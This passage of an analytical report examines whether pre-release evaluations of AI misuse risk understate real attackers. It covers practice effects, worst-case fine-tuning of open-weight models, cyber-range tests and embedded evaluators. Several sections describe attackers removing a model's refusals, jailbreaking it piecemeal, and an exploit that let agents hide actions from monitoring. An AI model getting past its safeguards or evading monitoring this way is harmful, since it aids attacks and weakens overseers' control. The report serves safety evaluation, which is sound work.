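An attacker with a year to work could spend much of it getting better at using the model. If practice makes a large difference, a four-day evaluation would miss some of what that attacker could do with the model, and an eight-week trial might too. Studies of ordinary users and programmers have found less improvement with practice than one might expect.

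### Anthropic's comparison of older and newer users

The largest study is the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) sampled about a million conversations from 5 to 12 February. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, including some who had joined the day before. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. (The summary puts the advantage at 10%, presumably in relative terms, since a rise from 50% to 55% is both 5 points and 10%.)

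The two groups also asked for different things. Longer-standing users were 7 points more likely to use Claude for work, and their requests took more education to understand. Anthropic therefore compared people doing the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, and the gap fell to about 3 points. The gap was about 4 points with further controls for the model, the type of use and the country.

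Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and model judges make mistakes that could widen or narrow the gap. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label conversations in a similar way, and estimates that one human annotator would have agreed with 72% of the labels and another with 81%. GPT-4o-mini often marked a conversation as incomplete because the user had no concrete task and had only said "Hi". If Claude does the same, experienced users who state their task clearly would score higher without getting better answers.

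Other evidence suggests that a judge could underrate skilled users. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had models label about 21,000 ChatGPT transcripts and found at least one sign of failure in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. Fluent users attempted harder tasks and objected when an answer was wrong, while beginners tended to accept it. A judge that relies on complaints would miss many of the beginners' failures.

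### Learning, cohorts and departures

One of three explanations Anthropic considers for the gap is learning by doing, in which people discover how to get what they want from Claude. People who had used Claude longer were more likely to refine their work with it over several turns and less likely to give it a single instruction, which could be a habit they had learned.

Another explanation is that people who signed up early were more technical to begin with. The controls remove some of this difference, but they can't distinguish a good programmer from a poor one who makes the same request.

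The third is that unsuccessful users leave, and Anthropic doesn't observe people who have stopped using Claude. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 40%, and nobody improves. Six months later, 70% of the stronger users remain but only 30% of the weaker ones.

New users: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%

Remaining users: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

Departures alone have produced a four-point gap. Anthropic's data come from a single week, so they can't show how much of the real gap is due to departures. Anthropic says only that the result is consistent with learning by doing, though The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* treats it as proof that practice improves skill.

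Evaluators need to know which explanation is right. If people improve through practice, evaluators need a longer trial or more experienced participants. If the gap comes from who signed up and who stayed, extra weeks won't help, but recruiting more capable people will. Attackers still using a model after six months have probably gone through the same selection, so a random group of beginners would represent them poorly under either explanation.

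### Following the same people over time

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 people who apparently started using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Task completion rose by only 0% to 2%. People who became heavy users already behaved differently in their earliest conversations, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

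This is evidence against rapid learning, though it concerns an old chatbot that people mostly used to look up facts. An average could also hide a few people who improved a lot, and the weak measure of completion could miss real progress.

Studies of programmers can measure finished work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed that it had saved them 20% of their time. They mainly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the measured slowdown is now out of date.

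The trial also gives some evidence about practice. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Excluding up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks made little difference, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. Above 50 hours there seemed to be a speedup of about 25%, but it came from one developer. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported past experience to more than 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including their tasks reduces the apparent speedup to roughly zero. With so few people, the trial could have missed a real benefit from practice, but it doesn't support a large one.

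METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. The returning developers may have had more practice, but the two confidence intervals overlap heavily and both include zero. Many keen AI users refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how large. Researchers running uplift trials could have the same trouble getting practised users into the comparison group.

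*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. It measured output in pull requests, which are batches of code submitted for review. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing. The researchers' main estimate is that by April 2026, with the experience developers had built up, output was 1.46 times what it would have been without AI.

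Growth after the initial rise: 1.46 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.3

This factor of 1.3 probably overstates the effect of practice. Three new Claude models came out during the study, and monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, so He and colleagues couldn't separate practice from better models. When they tested their method with an invented release date, it appeared to have as much effect as the real ones. Developers who write more code also accumulate more experience with AI, so their experience may partly result from their high output rather than cause it.

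The timing doesn't look much like learning either. In the month-by-month estimates, output was 1.51 times the earlier level after three months of AI use, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. People usually learn fastest at the beginning, but here output grew much more between months six and nine than between months three and six. For many developers, those last three months fell in early 2026, when they had stronger models and were using them more heavily.

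*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor. According to *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), their gains in speed came mostly in the first two months and then disappeared. A short evaluation of those projects would have overestimated the lasting benefit.

Users' own impressions can't establish whether they improve with practice. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and found that those with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. But the developers in METR's first trial had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated a chatbot as more competent with each session, but they may have become better at using it or just more inclined to trust it.

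### Practised evaluators and changing models

A short evaluation misses only the practice that attackers have and evaluators lack, and many evaluators use models every day. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It used a model to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the implied time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. METR regards these as soft upper limits on the true benefit. The person with the largest saving averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between one and one and a half. METR can't say that this caused the difference, but evaluators could run more agents at once without months of practice.

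Evaluators lack experience with the particular model they are testing. Attackers can't gain much experience with a closed model either, because developers replace their models within months. An attacker who switches to the new model gets any extra capability it has, but some of what they learned about the old model's behavior no longer applies.

General skill seems to carry over through these changes. Claude Opus 4.5 was three months old when Anthropic took its sample, and Opus 4.6 came out at about the same time. Nobody had six months of experience with either, so any skill that longer-term users brought to them must have come from earlier models. Evaluators who worked on those models would have the same advantage. An attacker with an open-weight model can study one version for years, so evaluators have more reason to allow for model-specific practice before an open-weight release.

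The useful skills may also be changing. In the June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) cautioned that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, whereas the median Claude Code session for a blog post had a single human prompt. Someone who has spent six months learning to steer a chatbot may get little advantage from that practice when an agent does the whole job. Setting up several agents and checking their work could matter more, and we can learn little from the March comparison about how quickly people pick up those skills.

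### Methods that other people publish

Attackers can also improve without practising, by copying what others have worked out. Across all Bing Copilot users, completion and the complexity of requests rose about three times as much as they did within individuals. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute the larger rise to newcomers, who arrived with different habits from earlier users, and suggest that people were learning as a group even though individuals hardly changed. The newcomers may have been different kinds of people, but an attacker who starts a year after release can still read a year's worth of other people's advice first.

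A published method, such as Project Naptime's tools, can raise a model's score by far more than the few points in Anthropic's comparison. But popular methods don't always work. Potts and Sudhof found that 4,335 of the roughly 27,000 transcripts they originally sampled used versions of one viral prompt, meant to write instructions for the image generator Midjourney. The results often didn't match what the user had asked for. An attacker who copies popular methods may waste a lot of time, so evaluators shouldn't treat every published trick as an increase in capability.

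Individual practice and public know-how need separate allowances because practice depends on the hours an attacker spends, while public know-how depends on the time since the test. Even an attacker who works for a single weekend can use methods that didn't exist when the evaluators finished.

### How large a correction to make

For ordinary conversations, the evidence supports adding about 3 to 4 percentage points to results from newer users, though the true effect of practice may be close to zero. Professional evaluators already resemble Anthropic's experienced group, so their results need little or no correction for general skill. For programmers' code output, a factor of 1.3 over about nine months is a generous allowance for practice because it also includes the effect of better models.

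Nobody has measured a correction for dangerous tasks, and using the one for ordinary tasks would require guessing how it changes when success is rare. Suppose experience raises success on ordinary tasks from 50% to 54%, and a beginner has a 1% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task. Adding four percentage points would raise that chance to 5%, but increasing the odds in the same proportion would raise it only to about 1.2%.

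A small improvement can also compound over several steps. If an attack has five independent stages and practice raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 54%, the chance of completing the attack rises by almost half, from about 3.1% to 4.6%.

Before practice: 0.50⁵ ≈ 3.1%

After practice: 0.54⁵ ≈ 4.6%

Attackers may learn faster or more slowly than ordinary users, depending on how soon they can tell whether an attempt has worked. They also have to learn to get past refusals, which most people in these studies had no reason to practise. Evaluators who test a version without refusals don't need to correct for this difference.

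A developer whose claim depends on beginners' results should therefore check whether it holds at both 1.2% and 5%, and should describe these figures as assumptions. If the claim fails at 5%, the developer could test people who already have months of experience with similar models. Their results would be better evidence than a correction based on office work.

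## Counting the advantages that evaluators have

Attackers usually have more time than evaluators and may have practised more, but evaluators have other advantages. They can often use a model that never refuses, they have specialist colleagues, and their practice targets may be easier than real ones. A model that succeeds under these conditions might still fail for most attackers. These advantages also make a model's failure more informative, because a model that fails with so much help would probably fail for someone with less.

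### Access, staff and answer keys

A user of a closed model has to get past its refusals and filters, preferably without the developer noticing and closing the account. Evaluators with an unrestricted version can skip this work. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took several hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in December 2025. With an earlier generation of models, it had taken them minutes. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Safeguards that take experts several hours to defeat might stop an amateur, but they would hardly delay a group with six months.

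Refusals are also less of an obstacle to people who ask for one innocent-looking step at a time. For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote 100 neutrally worded technical requests that a working hacker might make. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 93% of them, but only 8% of the openly criminal requests in a standard test. GPT-4 answered 99% and 13%, respectively. The two sets asked for different things, so wording may not explain the whole gap, and both models are old. Still, an unrestricted model may give evaluators little advantage over attackers who seek hacking help piecemeal.

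Specialist staff can matter more than the choice of model. In June 2026 the UK government reported that teams using frontier models for cyber defence got their best results by giving the models narrow jobs within a structured process and having an expert check anything important. An attacker who can't design such a process would get less from the same model.

But evaluators don't always use their advantages. The consultancy Booz Allen gave each model an attacking machine with no supporting software, and only Claude Mythos got all the way through a defended network. Adding cheap software erased the models' ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Attackers can add software too, so the original test probably understated what they could do with the other models.

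Evaluators also usually know the right answers. Suppose a model writes a correct biology protocol one time in five, and evaluators let it try twelve times.

At least one correct protocol in twelve: 1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%

One protocol picked at random: 20%

The evaluators could report 93%, while an attacker who can't tell good protocols from bad ones would have a 20% chance of using a correct one. Hackers, by contrast, can usually tell when they have succeeded.

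### OpenAI takes the attacker's part

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's own training software and its most effective methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour the trainer wants.

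The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, giving it a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. But the retrained version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built a dataset to teach this skill. The researchers also had the model answer some questions many times and took its most common answer, as an attacker without an answer key might, but this didn't improve its scores.

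The hacking version improved only slightly on professional-level challenges, and the gain could be due to chance. Without hints, it solved none of the five simulated networks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which hacking practice did little to fix. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

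Overall, the retrained models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this testing, and the company based the inability argument mentioned earlier on it.

The safety margin in biology may have been small. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on four outside tests run with SecureBio, and METR (2025) pointed out in its review of the method that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance but didn't disclose them, so outsiders can't calculate the margin.

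METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented, including five of the six METR considered urgent. OpenAI had asked reviewers to propose only changes it could make in 14 business days, so the review excluded slower ways of strengthening the attack.

The study is a good stand-in for amateurs and small groups, and for most criminal groups too. A budget of more than $1 million exceeds what RAND allows its criminal syndicates, and few syndicates have anything like OpenAI's training software. It is a weaker stand-in for three kinds of attacker:

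- Someone with better agent software. Wallace and colleagues used basic browser and terminal tools, and acknowledge that software in which a model delegates work to others might have done better.
- A state or company that can retrain the model extensively, perhaps with the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.
- An amateur who downloads a version that somebody more capable has improved. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the result, which OpenAI's threat model excluded.

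Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss. They therefore underestimated what attackers could already do with those models, and may have overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

### A 32-step attack without defenders

AISI's simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, contains about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, released to a few testers in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and 22 steps on average.

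The network had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. These omissions tend to make the model look more dangerous than it would be against such a system. Starting the model inside the network also tends to do this, because an outside attacker must first get in.

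But AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven earlier models showed no plateau either, and each tenfold increase in the computing budget added a similar amount of progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the original set-up as a standard agent with common hacking tools. An attacker with a larger budget or better software might therefore finish more often than 3 times in 10.

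A month later, Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals run from 7% to 65% for the first result and from 26% to 88% for the second. But the model also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which it had never managed in April.

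Experiments on other simulated networks suggest how much the missing defenders matter. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks and 0% to 55% of the time when AI defenders were present. In one military scenario, the defender contained the attack completely. In a business scenario, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%. Undefended tests can therefore greatly overstate an attacker's chances, but the effect of defenders varies too much to calculate a correction for The Last Ones from these results.

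### A harder network in December 2026

AISI has since removed some of these simplifications. Its newer network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), no intentionally planted route to compromise. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed.

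A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). RAND's amateur has $1,000, enough for five such runs.

The evaluators still had several advantages. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI responding to the intrusion. AISI also had to switch off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

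The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the findings aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Both can be right, because AISI's result is a minimum only for what the models can do on that network, where a better agent or a human helper might get more from them. An attacker might achieve less against defenders who are watching and can respond.

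Real targets aren't always harder than simulated ones, either. Haigh notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many working business networks. In a separate two-week test, AISI staff ran several models against a copy of the institute's own computing platform. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The staff knew the platform well, so an outsider might have needed longer, but the weakness was real and routine review would probably have missed it. Attackers who can choose among many organisations will look for poorly defended ones, so a weak practice network may be realistic for them.

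### Whether attackers would bother

A capable model adds little danger if attackers have no use for it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that evaluators should consider whether a model has a capability, whether attackers would adopt it, and how much harm would follow. They think attackers are more likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack many targets at once, needs little skill or helps them evade defences.

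Lukošiūtė and Swanda give phishing emails as a cautionary example. Language models could write convincing ones from 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. A monitoring group saw phishing fall sharply when a provider of free web domains closed, which suggests that scammers had been limited by access to domains rather than by their ability to write emails. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study, chatbots answered about 90% of hackers' questions and were right about half the time. They rated the risk as moderate because this help sped up known techniques but did not let complete novices carry out whole attacks.

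Much of that argument no longer holds for cyberattacks. It concerned models that answered single questions, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a whole intrusion for $168. That is cheap, and an attacker can run many copies in parallel. As the record of known malicious users showed, free software now automates much of the work of setting up agents, and both criminals and state-linked groups have adopted it. On three of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's four criteria, then, attackers have good reason to use the strongest models. The fourth, evading defences, remains open because AISI hasn't yet tested these models against active defenders.

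Epoch AI notes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that a high score doesn't lead directly to severe harm. But it doesn't show that attackers had no use for the model, because the safeguards may have worked or attackers may have needed more time.

### Laboratory skill

The case that capability isn't the bottleneck is stronger for biological weapons. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that written instructions leave out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully put into words. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they have it. Some exists only in a team that has worked together, and some in how an organisation runs its work.

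Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but still took five years to produce it. The designers had to work alongside the factory's staff, and adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took three years of experiments. If trained specialists with state support had this much trouble, a novice with a chatbot would probably have more. A novice also can't tell when the chatbot's advice is wrong.

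The multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge" that Wallace and colleagues used can only cover the part that people can write down, which is another reason to expect written tests to overstate the danger. Ouagrham-Gormley also criticises assessments that stop once someone has designed or made an agent, since an attacker must still scale up production, keep the agent stable and find a way to spread it.

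Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments have been flawed because they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is a good counterexample to the idea that amateurs can't learn difficult practical work. But making an explosive isn't the same as growing a virus, and we can't infer from one success how many others failed.

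The Belfer Center at Harvard is closer to Brent and McKelvey's view, expecting models to substitute for some knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire. A more cautious analysis from the University of Cambridge suggests that AI might not transform the risk but could weaken these barriers as laboratories automate and standardise their work. People would have less to learn by hand if a machine followed the same procedure everywhere.

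Direct evidence about the newest models is lacking. DSIT reported that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before, but the large trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on finishing the core tasks. Both results came from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models may diagnose a failed experiment better, but GPT-6 Astra's success on a computer network is weak evidence that it can teach someone to handle cells. For now, it is reasonable to treat tacit knowledge as a serious barrier for novices and a much smaller one for trained scientists, who already have some of it.

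### When attackers have the weights

Attackers who have the weights aren't bound by the developer's safeguards. Those who can't train away the model's refusals themselves can often download a version that someone else has altered to remove them. Evaluators keep the advantages of their staff, their answer keys and their choice of target, and attackers still have to break into a network or master laboratory work.

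Suppose an attacker using a closed model has a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 25% chance of getting into the target's network. The model then has a 30% chance of completing the attack, and the defenders miss it half the time.

Closed model: 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.75%

With the weights: 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 3.75%

With 100 independent attackers, the chance of at least one success rises from about 53% to 98%. All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an evaluator who measured only the 30% could overestimate each attacker's chances while the developer still faced a serious risk.

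Publishing the weights gives these advantages to everyone, while theft at first gives them only to the thief, who can then sell or publish the weights. The thief is probably skilled and well funded, and may already have been the developer's main worry. A developer of a closed model should therefore say whether its claim would still hold if the weights were stolen.

Attackers may not need to steal anything if they can wait for open-weight models to catch up. On a set of 70 hacking tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models from four to five months earlier, The Decoder reports. In early 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was wider on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI cautions that this lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps in capability.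 But it thinks some may reach the level of its December results in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

### The direction of each bias

In the table, "overstates" means that the factor makes attackers look more capable than they are, and "understates" means the opposite.

| Factor in the evaluation | Direction of bias | Attackers to whom it applies |
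|---|---|---|
| No refusals, filters, monitoring or bans | Overstates | Users of closed models, especially amateurs; nobody who has the weights |
| Further training by the developer | Overstates | Users of closed models; also unskilled attackers with the weights, until someone shares a retrained version |
| Large computing budget | Overstates | Amateurs and small groups, unless they use stolen accounts |
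| Specialist staff | Overstates | Amateurs; professional groups much less |
| Known answers to score against | Overstates | Attackers in biology or chemistry who can't check results; hackers much less |
| No defenders or penalties for alerts | Overstates | Anyone attacking a well-monitored organisation; less so those who pick weak targets |
| Start inside the network | Overstates | Outsiders; not insiders or people with stolen passwords |
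| Written tests in place of laboratory work | Overstates | Novices; trained scientists much less |
| Assumption that attackers will adopt the model | Overstates | Attackers with a cheaper method that already works |
| Cap on tokens or running time | Understates | Anyone who can pay for longer runs |
| Basic agent software and no human guidance | Understates | Skilled groups, and amateurs who download better software |

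## Narrowing the gap before release

Evaluators who know that an attacker will have more time, people or computing power can compensate in several ways before release. More time, more searchers and better-chosen tests can raise their best result. A safety margin changes the point at which the developer acts, without changing the result itself. Staged access keeps the model away from most attackers while testing continues.

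### Testing during training

Evaluators spend part of a short access period connecting their software, learning how the model tends to behave and finding mistakes in their own tests. If the developer shares checkpoints during training, they can do this work on an unfinished model and use the final days for measurement. This mainly reduces the advantage attackers get from having more practice with the model. But the developer has to secure more copies of the model and support outsiders while its engineers are busy.

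Training after an early checkpoint can add capability, so evaluators who rely on that checkpoint's results may underestimate the finished model. They should at least retest the final version on the tasks the checkpoint narrowly failed.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argued for earlier testing because a thief could steal the weights, or an employee could misuse the model, long before public release. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds the example of the attack on Hugging Face, which arose during development and which tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught. That is a good reason to watch how models behave during training. But most attackers after release will have the finished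 model, so early tests can only supplement the final ones.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may dispute a redaction in public.

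On 16 November, OpenAI named its evaluators as METR, Apollo and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). But OpenAI can withhold information from them on security or intellectual-property grounds and chooses which staff they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Both objections seem right, since an employee studying the same questions wouldn't normally need the company's permission to talk to a colleague.

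Six people working for four months provide about 510 working days, far more than the few days that outside testers have usually had. But Apollo will spend them studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI's other embedded evaluators are also studying alignment, monitoring and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SecureBio does test whether models can help with biological weapons, but it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Its current task is to review a chapter of a risk report. So far, then, embedding has done little to strengthen inability arguments about misuse.

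The best evidence of what internal access for outside evaluators can achieve comes from a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

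Two people found all this in three weeks, but they were inspecting a monitoring system, and access to the code helps directly with that. A virologist testing what information a model can provide would gain less from source code than from a version of the model that never refuses, or from the developer's help with fine-tuning.

Embedding also ties up people who are in short supply. NPR quotes an estimate that the field consists of a few dozen organisations, and the companies choose among them. One of Anthropic's choices, the consultancy Accenture, is also a business partner that promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms.

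### Fixed waiting periods

A waiting period keeps a release date from cutting testing short. In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes one that begins when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the auditor would notice if the developer later swapped in a different model. The developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing for the next 10 days, which might rise to 90 as problems become harder to find. In an emergency, the auditor can allow the checkpoint to be used early for one named purpose.

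Developers could keep training the checkpoint during the wait. A stricter rule would forbid this, but annawang rejects it, partly because it would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints. The drawback of the milder rule is that the company's researchers can't use their best model for a while.

The proposal sets a minimum length but can't ensure anyone uses the time well. Ten calendar days contain six to eight weekdays, well short of the 20 business days evaluators often need. Ninety days would be close to the 95 days the median American terrorist plot took to plan. Either period helps only if evaluators have the model, staff and computing power from the first day.

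Anthropic adopted a narrower rule on 30 November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to develop more capable successors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company designed the rule to slow AI that improves itself. The rule restricts one internal use and doesn't guarantee evaluators two weeks of testing.

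AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. The warning makes most sense for dangers that begin inside the company. An extra month before release can still help evaluators estimate what outside attackers could do, if they spend it testing.

### Bounties and open competitions

An elicitation bounty pays outsiders to elicit better performance from a model than the evaluators could. It adds people and, more importantly, different ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolding to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

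Palisade Research tried the idea in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking contests that AI agents entered alongside human teams. In the first, 403 teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges that involved breaking codes and working out how programs function. AI teams competed for $7,500 in prizes. Palisade had chosen the challenges expecting its own agent to solve about half of them.

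Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 challenges, and the best of them finished 20th overall. A second contest a week later had 8,129 human teams and a more varied set of 62 challenges, and the best agent came 859th. The table gives the results for four of the agents.

| Agent | Who prepared it | First contest, of 20 | Second contest, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | An outside start-up, in about 500 hours | 19 | 20 |
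| Imperturbable | One outside individual, in 17 hours | 19 | Did not enter |
| Claude Code | Palisade, with ready-made software and a prompt | 19 | 5 |
| React&Plan | Palisade, with its own earlier design | 14 | 2 |

If Palisade had relied on React&Plan alone, it would have recorded 70% in the first contest instead of 95%. But its own second agent did as well as the best outsiders, so the result is better evidence for trying several kinds of software than for inviting outsiders. In the second contest, the only outside AI team solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. Petrov and Volkov explain that their software wasn't designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. Bounties are meant to attract teams that avoid the organisers' mistakes, as this one did, but it happened only once.

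The contest cost Palisade little because other people worked for little pay. CAI and Imperturbable spent about 517 hours on their agents between them, so even if they had shared the whole $7,500, they would have earned less than $15 an hour. Palisade also invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although one it hadn't invited took part. So if nobody claims a bounty, the organisers need to know how many capable people tried, and for how long, before they treat that as evidence of inability.

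Running a bounty before release would also require the developer to give strangers access to an unreleased model. Evaluators can avoid this by holding the contest on the previous model and running the winning software on the new one themselves. They can also use existing contests. In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in several competitions for human hackers. Claude often finished in the top 25% but lagged behind the best teams on the hardest challenges.

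### Automated elicitation

AI agents can do some of the searching. An agent writes a prompt or a tool, runs the model under test, reads what went wrong and tries again. The hacking agent that Wei and colleagues improved for less than $36 used simple versions of this loop. Automation reduces the attacker's advantage in labour and number of attempts, and its main cost is computing.

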